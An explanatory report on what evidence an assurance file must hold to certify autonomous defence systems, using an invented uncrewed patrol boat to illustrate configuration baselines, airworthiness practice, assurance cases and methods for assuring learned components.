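# Evidence for certifying autonomous defence systems: what the file must contain and how it stays tied to the system tested

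## What certification means for an autonomous defence system, and what goes in the file

Certification of an autonomous defence system is a formal decision that a particular system may enter service for stated uses and within stated limits. The official or body that makes this decision, the certifying authority, does not need to have seen the system operate. It decides from a set of records called the assurance file, which contains test reports, logs, descriptions of hardware and software, lists of known faults, and the signatures of other officials. Many of the difficulties of certification arise because the file describes the system as it was when the records were made, while the certificate covers the system that people will operate later.

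The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a handbook for engineers who test these systems during development, treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as a means of carrying it out. Testers therefore judge an AI component mainly by its performance, such as how often it identifies an object correctly, and the autonomous system as a whole by its effectiveness in a mission.

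### An invented patrol boat

In this invented example, a navy wants an unarmed, uncrewed patrol boat to watch the approaches to a harbour. The boat carries a navigation radar, daylight and thermal cameras, a satellite positioning receiver, and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System, the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity, position and course. An operator ashore sees the camera pictures and a chart, and can take the helm or stop the engines over a radio link.

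The invented boat has four functions. It follows a route the operator has drawn, using conventional control software. It avoids collisions by applying hand-written rules to the objects its sensors detect. It classifies vessels into types such as fishing boat, tanker or dinghy, using a neural network the builder trained on labelled pictures. It also follows a vessel at a set distance once the operator has selected one. These functions depend on one another. If the classifier mistakes a sailing boat for a buoy, the collision rules receive wrong information and may lead to an accident even if they work exactly as written.

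### Tests, approvals and permission to deploy

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the design, and checks whether the system meets its requirements. Under American policy, it begins while officials are still drafting those requirements, so that each one is measurable and testable. Operational testing tests the system in conditions close to those of service to establish whether it is effective in the mission, suitable for the unit that must run and maintain it, and able to survive. The invented boat could pass developmental testing because it turns away from an obstacle at the specified distance every time, yet fail operational testing because at night the operator cannot tell from the screen why it has turned.

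Both kinds of testing produce findings, but neither authorises anyone to use the system. Safety approval is a judgement by the responsible official or board that the remaining hazards are acceptable for a stated use. Certification draws on the test findings and the safety approval to set the limits of use. Permission to deploy is a commander's decision about a particular operation, such as sending a boat to a certain harbour in a given week. A certified boat may still be refused permission, for example because a neighbouring state objects to uncrewed craft in its waters.

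The United States divides the decision among several approvals. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main American rulebook for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, makes the programme manager responsible for completing the "required certifications". It refers to other documents for the procedures, including its parent, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering lists contractor testing, government developmental testing, system safety assessment, security certifications and operational testing as separate activities that inform "the decision authorities". (The Department of Defense has gone by the name Department of War since a change under the Trump administration.) For weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09 adds two reviews by senior officials, one before formal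 development and one before fielding, though Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the White House has ordered a review and update of that directive. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from June 2026, would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law.

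A memorandum on counter-drone systems gives a plainer list of the approvals a new system may need. Not every counter-drone system is autonomous, but the approvals are general ones. The official announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four: an authority to operate, which lets a system run on and connect to the department's networks; spectrum certification, for its use of radio frequencies; a weapons safety review; and a legal review. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, so a system with all four approvals still needs someone's permission to act. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must also draw on clearances and test results that other services already hold, and must issue interim, conditional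 or time-limited approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. These details may have changed, since *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has reissued the guidance.

All this is American practice and does not show how other states divide the decision, but any divided approval process has the same weakness. The network official, the safety board and the lawyer read different parts of the file at different times, and nothing in the process itself ensures that they all approved the same version of the system. The memorandum bars a repeat safety review for the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change creates new risk. An official can apply that rule only if the earlier file recorded the configuration exactly.

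### Why autonomy changes the task

On a crewed patrol boat, a helmsman who knows that the radar loses small craft in heavy rain slows down and posts a lookout. Because a person is there to make such corrections, nobody has to prove in advance that the boat can cope on its own. On the invented boat, the operator ashore may be looking at another screen, or the link may be down. The Department of Defense guidebook calls the lack of continuous human control a key challenge of testing. The system must observe, orient, decide and act for itself across a wide range of conditions. Responsibility for safety shifts from the user to "the designer, developer, and tester". Much of the evidence that a navy once gathered over years of crew training and supervision now has to exist before the boat enters service.

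Learned software raises a separate difficulty because its logic can't be checked line by line. An engineer can read each of the invented boat's collision rules and judge whether it is right, but the classifier has no such rules to read. According to the Department of Defense manual, AI-enabled systems "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data", whereas conventional systems have manually coded logic. The builder can hand over a large set of numbers, along with the data and procedure that produced them. The file must identify the trained model itself as well as the data and procedure, because the manual warns that several training runs on the same inputs may yield different models.

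The difference from ordinary software is partly one of degree, because nobody inspects every path through a large hand-written program either. But an engineer who finds a fault in the collision rules can usually identify the faulty line and work out which other situations it affects, whereas engineers learn little from one misclassified trawler about how the system will classify the next. According to the guidebook, black-box components therefore lead to unknown performance in scenarios that nobody has tested. The manual also requires testers to evaluate models together with the rest of the system, and to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to fit the onboard computer.

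### What DoDM 5000.101 covers and leaves out

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual, usually cited as DoDM 5000.101, on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality, for AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department acquires. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward), generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) or "other advanced types of AI". The Director promises to update the manual when test procedures for these mature.

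The invented boat's classifier falls within that scope. But if the builder replaced the hand-written collision rules with software that had learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator, the manual would no longer cover collision avoidance, the function on which the lives of other people at sea most depend. The exclusion does not ban such software, and the boat would presumably still come under the general instruction on operational testing, but its testers would have no procedures written for the technique. The manual is not entirely consistent about this exclusion, since its instructions to test planners include allowing for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as a fault of generated content.

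The exclusion still appears to apply. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 but none to this one. No report of an amendment has surfaced since.

The office responsible for the manual has changed much more than the text. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, and the number had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. GAO found a greater risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not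 confirm a case. The list matters because the manual's procedures for outside review and approval of test documents apply to the programmes on it.

### The contents of the file

An assurance file for the invented boat would have six parts. The table pairs each part with the nearest requirement in DoDM 5000.101, a testing manual that was not written to specify a certification file.

| Part of the file | What it records | Example from the invented boat | Nearest requirement in DoDM 5000.101 |
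|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised autonomy | Functions the system may perform without human action, and the conditions on each | May avoid collisions at any time; may follow a vessel only after the operator selects it | Evaluation of the tasks of the system and its human users; definition of the operational space |
| Tested baseline | The exact combination of hardware, software, models, data and settings under test | Camera type, control software version, classifier file, alarm thresholds | Data and model versioning; data cards and model cards |
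| Scenarios and results | Starting conditions, events, measures of success and the outcome of every run | A fishing boat crosses the bow at dusk | Prioritised test cases; separate test datasets; a rationale for performance across the operational space |
| Transition and intervention logs | Each change of mode and each override, with time and cause | The operator takes the helm after a late turn | Evaluation of whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour; no explicit requirement for a log |
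| Deviations and limitations | Departures from requirements, test plan or intended configuration; conditions of poor or unknown performance | No runs in fog | Records of issues, unexpected outcomes and emergent behaviour; limitations in model cards |
| Approvals | Who approved which baseline, for what use, on what conditions and until when | Safety approval for daylight patrols in one harbour | Completion of "required certifications" under other documents |

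The operating envelope, which engineers also call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions of place, weather, traffic, threat and communications in which the authority permits use. A scenario is a defined test situation, and a run is one execution of it on one identified baseline, so fifty runs of the fishing boat at dusk still count as one scenario. A transition is any change from one mode of operation to another, whether a person or the system starts it. An intervention is narrower and happens only when a person or a safety monitor overrides or stops what the system was doing. If the operator of the invented boat takes the helm because the shift plan calls for it, the change is logged as a transition, but if the operator does so to avoid a kayak, it is logged as an intervention as well. The certifying authority will want to know how often interventions happened.

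Traceability connects the six parts. It means that someone can follow recorded links from a claim to the test result behind it and to the baseline that produced the result, and back again. A reader should be able to start with the claim that the invented boat gives way to small craft at night and find the particular runs that support it, then the particular classifier file used in those runs. An engineer who finds a defect in that file should be able to list every claim that depends on it. The Department of Defense manual uses "traceable" more loosely, for AI whose methods and data are open to audit and which the relevant personnel appropriately understand. A programme could meet that definition without being able to identify which classifier was aboard on a given night.

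Two of the documents in the table come from machine-learning practice. A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, its intended use, and which decisions about it affect the model's performance. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended use, its performance in a variety of relevant conditions, and how its developers measured that performance. For the invented boat, the data card would state that most of the training pictures show vessels in summer daylight, and the model card would report accuracy separately for day, night and rain.

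The manual is inconsistent about how firmly it requires these cards. Its rules for the test strategy, the master document that a programme writes to plan its testing, require both, but its paragraph on data management calls for them only "as necessary". Because the cards are part of a planning document, they can predate the operational tests, so someone has to revise them once results come in. A model card also describes only a component, so even an excellent card for the classifier doesn't show the certifying authority whether the invented boat turns in time.

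Under a newer rule, the baseline ought to include the AI used to develop the software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and to put that record into a "software evidence package". If an AI tool wrote part of the invented boat's route-following code, the package would identify the tool, even though no AI runs in that function at sea.

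The test strategy must also contain a monitoring plan to identify changes in the system's design or surroundings that may call for more testing. The rest of the file records past work, so the plan fits best among the approvals, as a condition of continued use. Some projects may not meet this requirement. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Those three probably had no monitoring plan to hand. However, the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and it concerned the department's general tenets for responsible AI, not this manual.

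### When the evidence is enough

Some in the Pentagon distrust files altogether. Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in an October 2026 letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which ones to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter was about Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Performance in the field is strong evidence, but it is evidence about one version of a system in one place. A commander elsewhere can rely on it only if somebody recorded which version was used and what happened.

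People who accept the need for a file disagree about what makes its evidence sufficient. Some hold that a certificate covers only the tested configuration, so the evidence is sufficient when the system entering service matches it. Others hold that records are not sufficient until someone organises them into an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. A third group holds that the authority should certify a system task by task, as evidence for each task accumulates, and make every certificate subject to renewal.

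## The view that a certificate covers only the configuration tested

A test result applies to the build that was tested. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat running version 12 of its control software gives way to all forty fishing boats it meets in testing. The builder then releases version 13, which changes only how strong a radar echo must be to count as an object. The builder's engineers expect the boat to behave as before, and they may be right, but nobody has tested version 13. Engineers who tie a certificate to the tested configuration say that extending it to version 13 means relying on the builder's expectations, which the navy paid for tests to avoid.

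The rule's defenders argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, so the rule is not pedantic even when only a single number changes. With a lower threshold, the invented boat might treat wave crests as objects and swerve away from them into the path of a real vessel. Even unchanged software can fail in new surroundings. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch because its guidance software, carried over from Ariane 4, could not handle a value, related to horizontal speed, that was larger than any the older rocket produced. Ariane 4's successful flights were sound evidence that the software worked on that rocket, but not that it would work on Ariane 5.

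The view also makes the certifying authority's job manageable. The authority compares a list of what was tested with a list of what is going to sea, and asks for new evidence where they differ. It does not have to decide whether the builder's account of a change is persuasive.

### How military airworthiness applies the view

Regulators of military aircraft have developed this practice furthest. They would not certify a boat, but the same steps apply to one. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) first agrees a set of requirements with the applicant, according to its *Initial and Continued Airworthiness*. This set, the type certification basis, comes mostly from an established airworthiness code, with additions for novel features or unconventional uses. Such a code contains hundreds of requirements, according to a since-replaced edition of the *Manual of Military Air System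 Certification*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority.

The applicant also proposes a means of compliance, the kind of evidence that will show the design meets a requirement. For the invented boat, the applicant might propose a trial on a measured course to show that it can stop within sixty metres, and a calculation to show that the hull would survive a grounding. DASA decides how closely to check each group of evidence, from spot checks to extensive reviews, based on how novel, complex and critical the design is and how well the designers have performed before. An applicant who starts gathering evidence before agreeing all this may have to gather it again.

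Approval then applies to the type design. This consists of the drawings and specifications that define the configuration, the materials and manufacturing processes, the airworthiness limitations, and any other data that allow someone to judge later aircraft by comparison. DASA certifies that the design meets the agreed requirements within specified conditions and limitations. Each aircraft built also needs its own certificate. An aircraft not yet shown to comply can fly only on a permit, under defined conditions and for a specified purpose, most often flight testing.

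Tying approval to a defined design also helps settle who answers for it. The British process grew out of the Nimrod Review, the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the division of responsibility for military aircraft between industry and military project teams was often confused, and he recommended clear lines of accountability.

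### Configuration, role and environment

A country that buys most of its aircraft from abroad can rarely get an exact match. DASA therefore lets applicants reuse evidence that another recognised authority has accepted, once they have compared configuration, role and environment. DASA's *CRE Assessments in Support of Aircraft Certification Programs* defines configuration as the aircraft's physical and functional attributes, role as how its operators fly and employ it, and environment as the physical and functional conditions in which it operates.

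The applicant makes the comparison requirement by requirement. If nothing relevant differs, the earlier certification counts in full. If a difference affects part of a requirement, the applicant adds evidence for that part, and if the difference is large, the applicant starts again. One difference can affect requirements for very different parts of the aircraft. For example, if Australian crews intend to land an aircraft harder than the original certification covers, the applicant must reassess both the strength of the undercarriage and the maintenance instructions for crash-rated seats.

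Evidence can therefore stop applying to a system even though it is still true. If the navy fits a new thermal camera to the hypothetical boat, the old night results remain true, but only for the old camera. If the boat stops watching the harbour and starts escorting tankers, its configuration is the same, but it now works beside steel hulls that block its radar. If it moves to a harbour where people fish from low wooden boats without lights, its configuration and role are unchanged, but the authority may learn very little from the earlier collision tests.

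In DASA's experience, differences in configuration are usually easy to find and usually require new evidence for the affected systems. Differences in role and environment are harder to find, partly because designers do not record their assumptions in those terms. DASA advises against leaving the comparison to engineers alone, since operators and other specialists find some differences that engineers miss.

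It also notes that role and environment tend to stay fairly constant over an aircraft's life, while configuration changes often. This pattern is less likely to hold for the invented boat's classifier, because its environment includes every new design of vessel that enters the harbour.

British rules have a similar structure. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA5012 Issue 3* calls for a safety assessment that defines the configuration and operating environment and identifies the limitations that keep that configuration safe. In practice, the view allows evidence from one build or setting to be used for another, but whoever wants to reuse it must show that it applies.

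### Why a neural network has no low-level requirements

Nobody can test every input to a complicated program, so aviation authorities also examine how its developers wrote it. They usually use DO-178C, a civil aviation standard that military regulators have also adopted. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes its five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The standard calls for tests based on requirements, a check on how much of the code those tests exercise, and traceability in both directions.

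Traceability depends on refining each requirement in stages. For the invented boat's collision rules, a system requirement might be to keep a hundred metres from other vessels. A high-level software requirement would be to order a turn whenever the software predicts a closer pass. The low-level requirements would specify which radar positions to use, how often to repeat the calculation and what rudder angle to order, in enough detail that a programmer could write the code without asking anything further. Every line of code should serve one of these requirements, so if the tests never run a line, either the tests are incomplete or the line should not be there.

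According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no commercial aircraft crash on record has been due to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 don't contradict this, because the flight-control software acted as its designers had specified, but on false readings from a single sensor. The standard is good at ensuring that code matches its requirements, but much less able to ensure that the requirements are right.

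For the invented boat's classifier, the builder can write a high-level requirement, such as recognising a sailing boat at five hundred metres in at least 95 out of 100 daylight pictures. Below that requirement are only the trained network's weights, which are numbers nobody specified in advance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. It cites an earlier European study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

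The check on code coverage also fails. A program that runs a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions that it repeats for every picture. One photograph of a buoy may exercise nearly all of that code, so a tester could report almost complete coverage without learning how the network handles sailing boats.

However, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* goes too far in treating such systems as non-deterministic by design. Once trained, a classifier like the one on the invented boat can give the same answer every time it receives the same picture on the same computer.

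### The British notice of 2025

Britain's Military Aviation Authority acknowledged the gap in low-level requirements in October 2025, in notice RN/2025/04, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*. The notice covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The regulator accepts that assuring AI has much in common with assuring other software, but finds significant differences "especially around low-level requirements and their verification". These differences may create risks that are difficult to quantify in the safety case for the whole system, and the regulator says it cannot yet prescribe a way of resolving them "without architectural mitigation".

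Architectural mitigation means arranging the system so that a mistake by the learned part does not directly cause an accident. On the invented boat, a simple conventional monitor could stop the engines whenever the radar showed anything within fifty metres, whatever the classifier called it. The classifier would still make the same mistakes, but they would be less likely to cause an accident, so the authority could accept weaker evidence about the classifier.

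The Military Aviation Authority asks applicants to set clear performance targets for AI components and to show that the components meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces a person or older software, the existing target may still apply, so a navy might require the hypothetical boat's classifier to do at least as well as a human lookout. The safety case should include the remaining risks and the uncertainty in any numerical estimates of them. For certified aircraft, the applicant must also raise a review item, through which the regulator agrees to the approach for that system.

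According to the notice, testing AI in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible, as it is for complex conventional software, and such testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". A boat identical to the tested one may therefore lack sufficient evidence, because the tests did not cover enough conditions. This counts against a crude version of the configuration view, in which matching the tested configuration is enough.

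American airworthiness officials had taken a similar position earlier in the U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), which warned that learned functions typically fail to meet all the verification expectations in the service's software criteria. Programmes that use them for safety-critical work may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance. In both countries, the regulator would still agree the requirements and the means of compliance first, but for learned software the parties have to work out many of those means from scratch.

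Sometimes the requirements are missing. According to DASA, the NATO airworthiness code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft excludes flights where the course is not predetermined or the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. DASA adds its own requirements where the code has gaps. But when it wrote its guidance, it had prescribed none for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, the nearest equivalent to the invented boat's collision avoidance, so applicants had to propose their own for approval.

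### Which conventional objectives survive

In 2025 three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, tried out a draft standard for learned components on two hypothetical military systems. Their paper, *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, suggests that the early stages of conventional practice still apply almost unchanged. One of the systems uses a neural network to find a receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during refuelling. Reviewers would check that its requirements were accurate, consistent, verifiable and in agreement with those of the larger system. The DO-178C objectives for ordinary software that appear in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) include all of these checks.

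After that, the requirements are traced to data instead of code. The refuelling system has to work under clear and cloudy skies, which the engineers refined into four lighting conditions: sunny and cloudy mornings, and sunny and cloudy afternoons. They required each condition to make up a quarter of the pictures in the training set and in most of the test sets, with the condition recorded alongside each picture. An auditor could trace the system requirement to individual pictures, but not to particular weights. The engineers judged the trained network by its average precision on pictures not used in training, with further tests of its resistance to disturbances and its uncertainty.

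De Cacqueray and colleagues concluded that the process could be applied to both systems, but their examples were undemanding. They assigned the refuelling detector to level D, where failures have minor effects, and the other system, which recognises military targets for a human operator, to level E. DO-178C requires far less at those levels than at level A, so the missing low-level requirements matter least there. SAE's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a more demanding use, in test flights where Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, controlled the movements of a Gripen E fighter.

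Nothing is ready to replace the missing objectives for such uses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of ways to certify machine learning, which found that no single method suffices at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives.

### Freezing the trained model

Defenders of the configuration view reply that engineers can freeze the weights after training and treat the whole network as one configuration item, a part identified and controlled as a unit. If a single weight changes, the network becomes a different item. The authority then no more needs to trace a requirement to each weight than to each crystal in a metal casting. For parts whose strength depends on how they are made, type designs already record the materials and the process. A defender could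 say that the training data and procedure belong in the type design for the same reason.

Regulators have accepted much of this. The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined operating envelope. It expects "significant certification challenges" for systems that perform safety functions and keep adapting in service. The draft standard that the Airbus engineers used also starts with models that finish learning before they enter service.

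Freezing answers the complaint that learned software cannot have a stable certificate because it keeps changing, but it does less for the missing low-level requirements. An engineer who has tested a bracket at ten tonnes has good physical reasons to expect it to hold nine, but nobody has comparable reasons to expect that a classifier which recognises a trawler at three hundred metres and at five hundred will also recognise it at four hundred. Pictures taken at sea never exactly match those used in the tests, so even if the builds are identical, the authority has to assume that the new pictures are similar enough to the old ones. No engineer can check that assumption by reading the classifier, so support for it has to come from statistics or from limits on the harm the classifier can do.

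Military use makes the assumption harder to defend. De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that a customer may keep operational details secret from the builder, leaving the operating envelope in the file incomplete or wrong. Opponents may also use decoys or jam the sensors. The engineers' target-recognition example allows for decoys by requiring them in 10 per cent of the training pictures and 40 per cent of the pictures used to test robustness, but the builder can include only the decoys it can think of.

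A frozen model also goes out of date. Suppose smugglers learn that a mast and a scrap of sail make the invented boat's classifier mistake a fast motor boat for a yacht. The builder could retrain the network within days, but the new weights would be a new configuration item with no test results. Until they were tested, the navy's only certified classifier would be the one the smugglers can fool. Someone who holds strictly to the configuration view would accept the delay, because nobody has seen an untested update work. The Airbus engineers expect military updates to be more frequent than civil ones and suggest that the draft standard may need adjusting to allow for them.

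## The view that evidence must be organised into a reasoned case

Even after a navy matches the boat at the quay to the tested baseline file by file, it must still assume that next month's waters will resemble those of the trials. Engineers who favour assurance cases want that assumption written down so that someone can challenge it. If the invented patrol boat's file holds three hundred passed tests, those results record what the boat did, but not why three hundred tests are enough or what they imply about an encounter with a wooden dinghy at dawn. Unless someone writes that reasoning down, each official at the certifying authority supplies their own, and nobody can check it.

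According to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, claims without evidence give people confidence that has no basis. When evidence isn't tied to claims, it comes from unfocused testing that satisfies a process without informing anyone's judgement. They are most concerned about a file that has plenty of claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because such a file looks complete.

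A review of 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions behind them, for example that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. Agentic AI systems, which choose their own tools and sources and keep memories between sessions, weaken all eight. Testers can therefore follow every procedure and still have little basis for predicting how such a system will behave in service. The review leaves out rule-based software and conventional machine learning, so its findings do not apply directly to the invented boat, whose classifier has a milder form of the problem.

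The practice of organising evidence into a reasoned case is older than AI. NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, traces British safety cases (assurance cases about safety) to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case, and British regulation has moved from prescribing methods towards setting goals.

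Some naval rules also start from goals. NATO's Naval Ship Code, a safety code for surface warships, sets a goal for each area, such as stability or fire safety, with performance requirements beneath it. A navy may use an unconventional design if it can justify the design and verify by trial or calculation that the design meets the requirements. The goal then serves as the claim, the justification as the argument, and the trial or calculation as the evidence.

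### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in claims-arguments-evidence notation, which has three kinds of box. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the boat detects small craft at 300 metres"; "detection is good" is too vague to count. An argument explains why the boxes beneath a claim are enough to establish it. Evidence is a record, such as a test report or a calculation. Goal Structuring Notation, also common, calls these three elements goals, strategies and solutions respectively, and adds symbols for context and assumptions.

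Whoever writes the case starts with the top claim. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), this claim should identify the versions of the system and its models, the operating domain, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk. The writer then breaks it into the smaller claims that must be true for it to hold, and explains why they are enough together. Each smaller claim is broken down in the same way until it is narrow enough for a test report or calculation to support it directly. The table follows one branch of a case for the invented boat.

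| Element | Text in the invented boat's case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | With control software version 12 and classifier file 7, the boat avoids collisions in the permitted waters by day, in visibility of at least two kilometres |
| Argument | A collision requires the boat to miss the other vessel, choose an unsafe manoeuvre, or carry out a safe one too late, so it is enough to rule out all three |
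| Claim A | The boat detects any craft over three metres long at 300 metres or more |
| Claim B | The collision rules then order a manoeuvre that keeps the boat 100 metres clear |
| Claim C | The engines and rudder complete the manoeuvre in time |
| Argument for A | The radar and the cameras each detect small craft, so one covers for the other |
| Evidence for A | Sea Trial Report 4 (radar detection of small craft) and Sea Trial Report 6 (camera detection of small craft) |

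A careful reader can see that the argument beneath the top claim does not cover another vessel turning towards the boat so late that no manoeuvre would help. The author must add a claim about such encounters or ask the authority to accept the risk. A folder of three hundred test reports would not have revealed this gap, because each report could be correct.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a trial report showing that the boat ran into a dinghy. Others cast doubt on the evidence, such as the fact that the camera in Report 6 was a different model from the one now aboard. The hardest to notice are reasons why the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

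Suppose a former coxswain on the review panel for the invented boat says that wooden dinghies return a weak radar echo and that low sun dazzles a daylight camera. Both sensors could therefore miss the same dinghy at dawn. Reports 4 and 6 are still accurate, but the argument that one sensor detects what the other misses no longer holds.

The test team answers with thirty approaches to a wooden dinghy with low sun behind it. Sea Trial Report 11 records that the thermal camera found the dinghy at 300 metres or more in 27 runs, and at about 150 metres in the other three. Claim A was false as written. A software fix would create a new version and put the earlier reports in doubt, so the navy restricts the boat to half speed for an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. Sea Trial Report 12 shows that at half speed the boat can turn away in time from a dinghy it detects at 150 metres. The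 author rewrites Claim A with a separate detection distance for those hours, and adds the speed limit to the top claim. The defeater has led the navy to promise less, with better support. (Whether thirty runs are enough is a matter for statistics.)

Each answer can itself face a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt it. For example, a thermal camera can fail to detect a dinghy on a morning when the sea is just as warm. The authority has to decide when the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. *Defeater Cards* (2026) examines how to record and manage defeaters and cites earlier work on generating them with AI.

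### AMLAS, a method for learned components

The branch above treats detection as a single step, but the boat must also classify what it detects, which it does with a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument patterns for such components and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages, which would apply to the invented boat's classifier as follows.

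1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole boat and decides which part of them the classifier has to meet. If the boat must give way to sailing vessels, the classifier's part is to tell a sailing boat from a buoy early enough.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns that part into measurable requirements for the model, covering performance and robustness. The target of 95 sailing boats in 100 daylight pictures would be one of these, and a nearly equal score with spray on the lens another. The team must also argue that 95 is enough for the boat to be safe.
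3. **Data.** The team specifies what the pictures must contain, then assembles separate sets for training, for tests during development, and for final verification. It has to justify any gaps, such as a shortage of pictures in snow.
4. **Learning.** Engineers train candidate models, compare them on the development tests, and log their choices and the reasons for them.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the training team test the chosen model on pictures its trainers have never used. For some properties they may be able to add a mathematical proof.
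6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model on the boat, tests it with the real cameras and computer, and shows how the rest of the boat copes when the classifier is wrong.

Each stage produces part of the argument as well as evidence. The stages run alongside development, and the team can return to one stage after a poor result in another. For example, if verification shows that the classifier confuses white sails with breaking waves, the team may return to the data stage to collect pictures of both.

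A trained network lacks low-level requirements. AMLAS replaces them with reasons for trusting the data and the tests, but those reasons can be weak. It also covers only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, so it would not help a builder whose boat learned to steer by trial and error.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how much work the method involves. It presents a complete safety case for the learned component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. AMLAS required 34 separate items of evidence, even though the system ran in a simulator and within a deliberately minimal operating envelope.

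### What British policy requires of projects and suppliers

The UK's main directive on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936. It acknowledges that traceability in learned software is often lost at the level of detailed requirements. Projects must instead show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement, which is much the same substitution as in AMLAS.

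The directive distinguishes what a project "must" do from what it "should" do. A project must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and must record where the data came from. It must test the AI across the whole operating envelope, including the boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and must demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. But the directive says only that a project "should" provide evidence for the argument that this testing is sufficient. A project could therefore run every compulsory test without explaining why the tests were enough. Other safety rules partly fill this gap by requiring a project to include the safety risks of AI in the safety case for the wider system.

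The rules for suppliers demand arguments more firmly. Project teams must have the same confidence in AI they buy as in AI the ministry develops. For a safety-related model, the supplier must show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety argument. Suppliers that build on third-party software, including open-source software, must develop "compelling arguments" that this software has not undermined confidence in the result. If the builder of the invented boat had started from a downloaded network, it would have to explain why flaws in the network's earlier training could not affect the boat.

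Risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate, and the confidence they require must match how heavily users will rely on the system. A rating of the ethical risk that remains after precautions determines who approves a project. The organisation concerned can approve a project with minor risk, while one with critical risk goes to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers. If the difficulty of assuring AI creates too much risk, the project must not use it.

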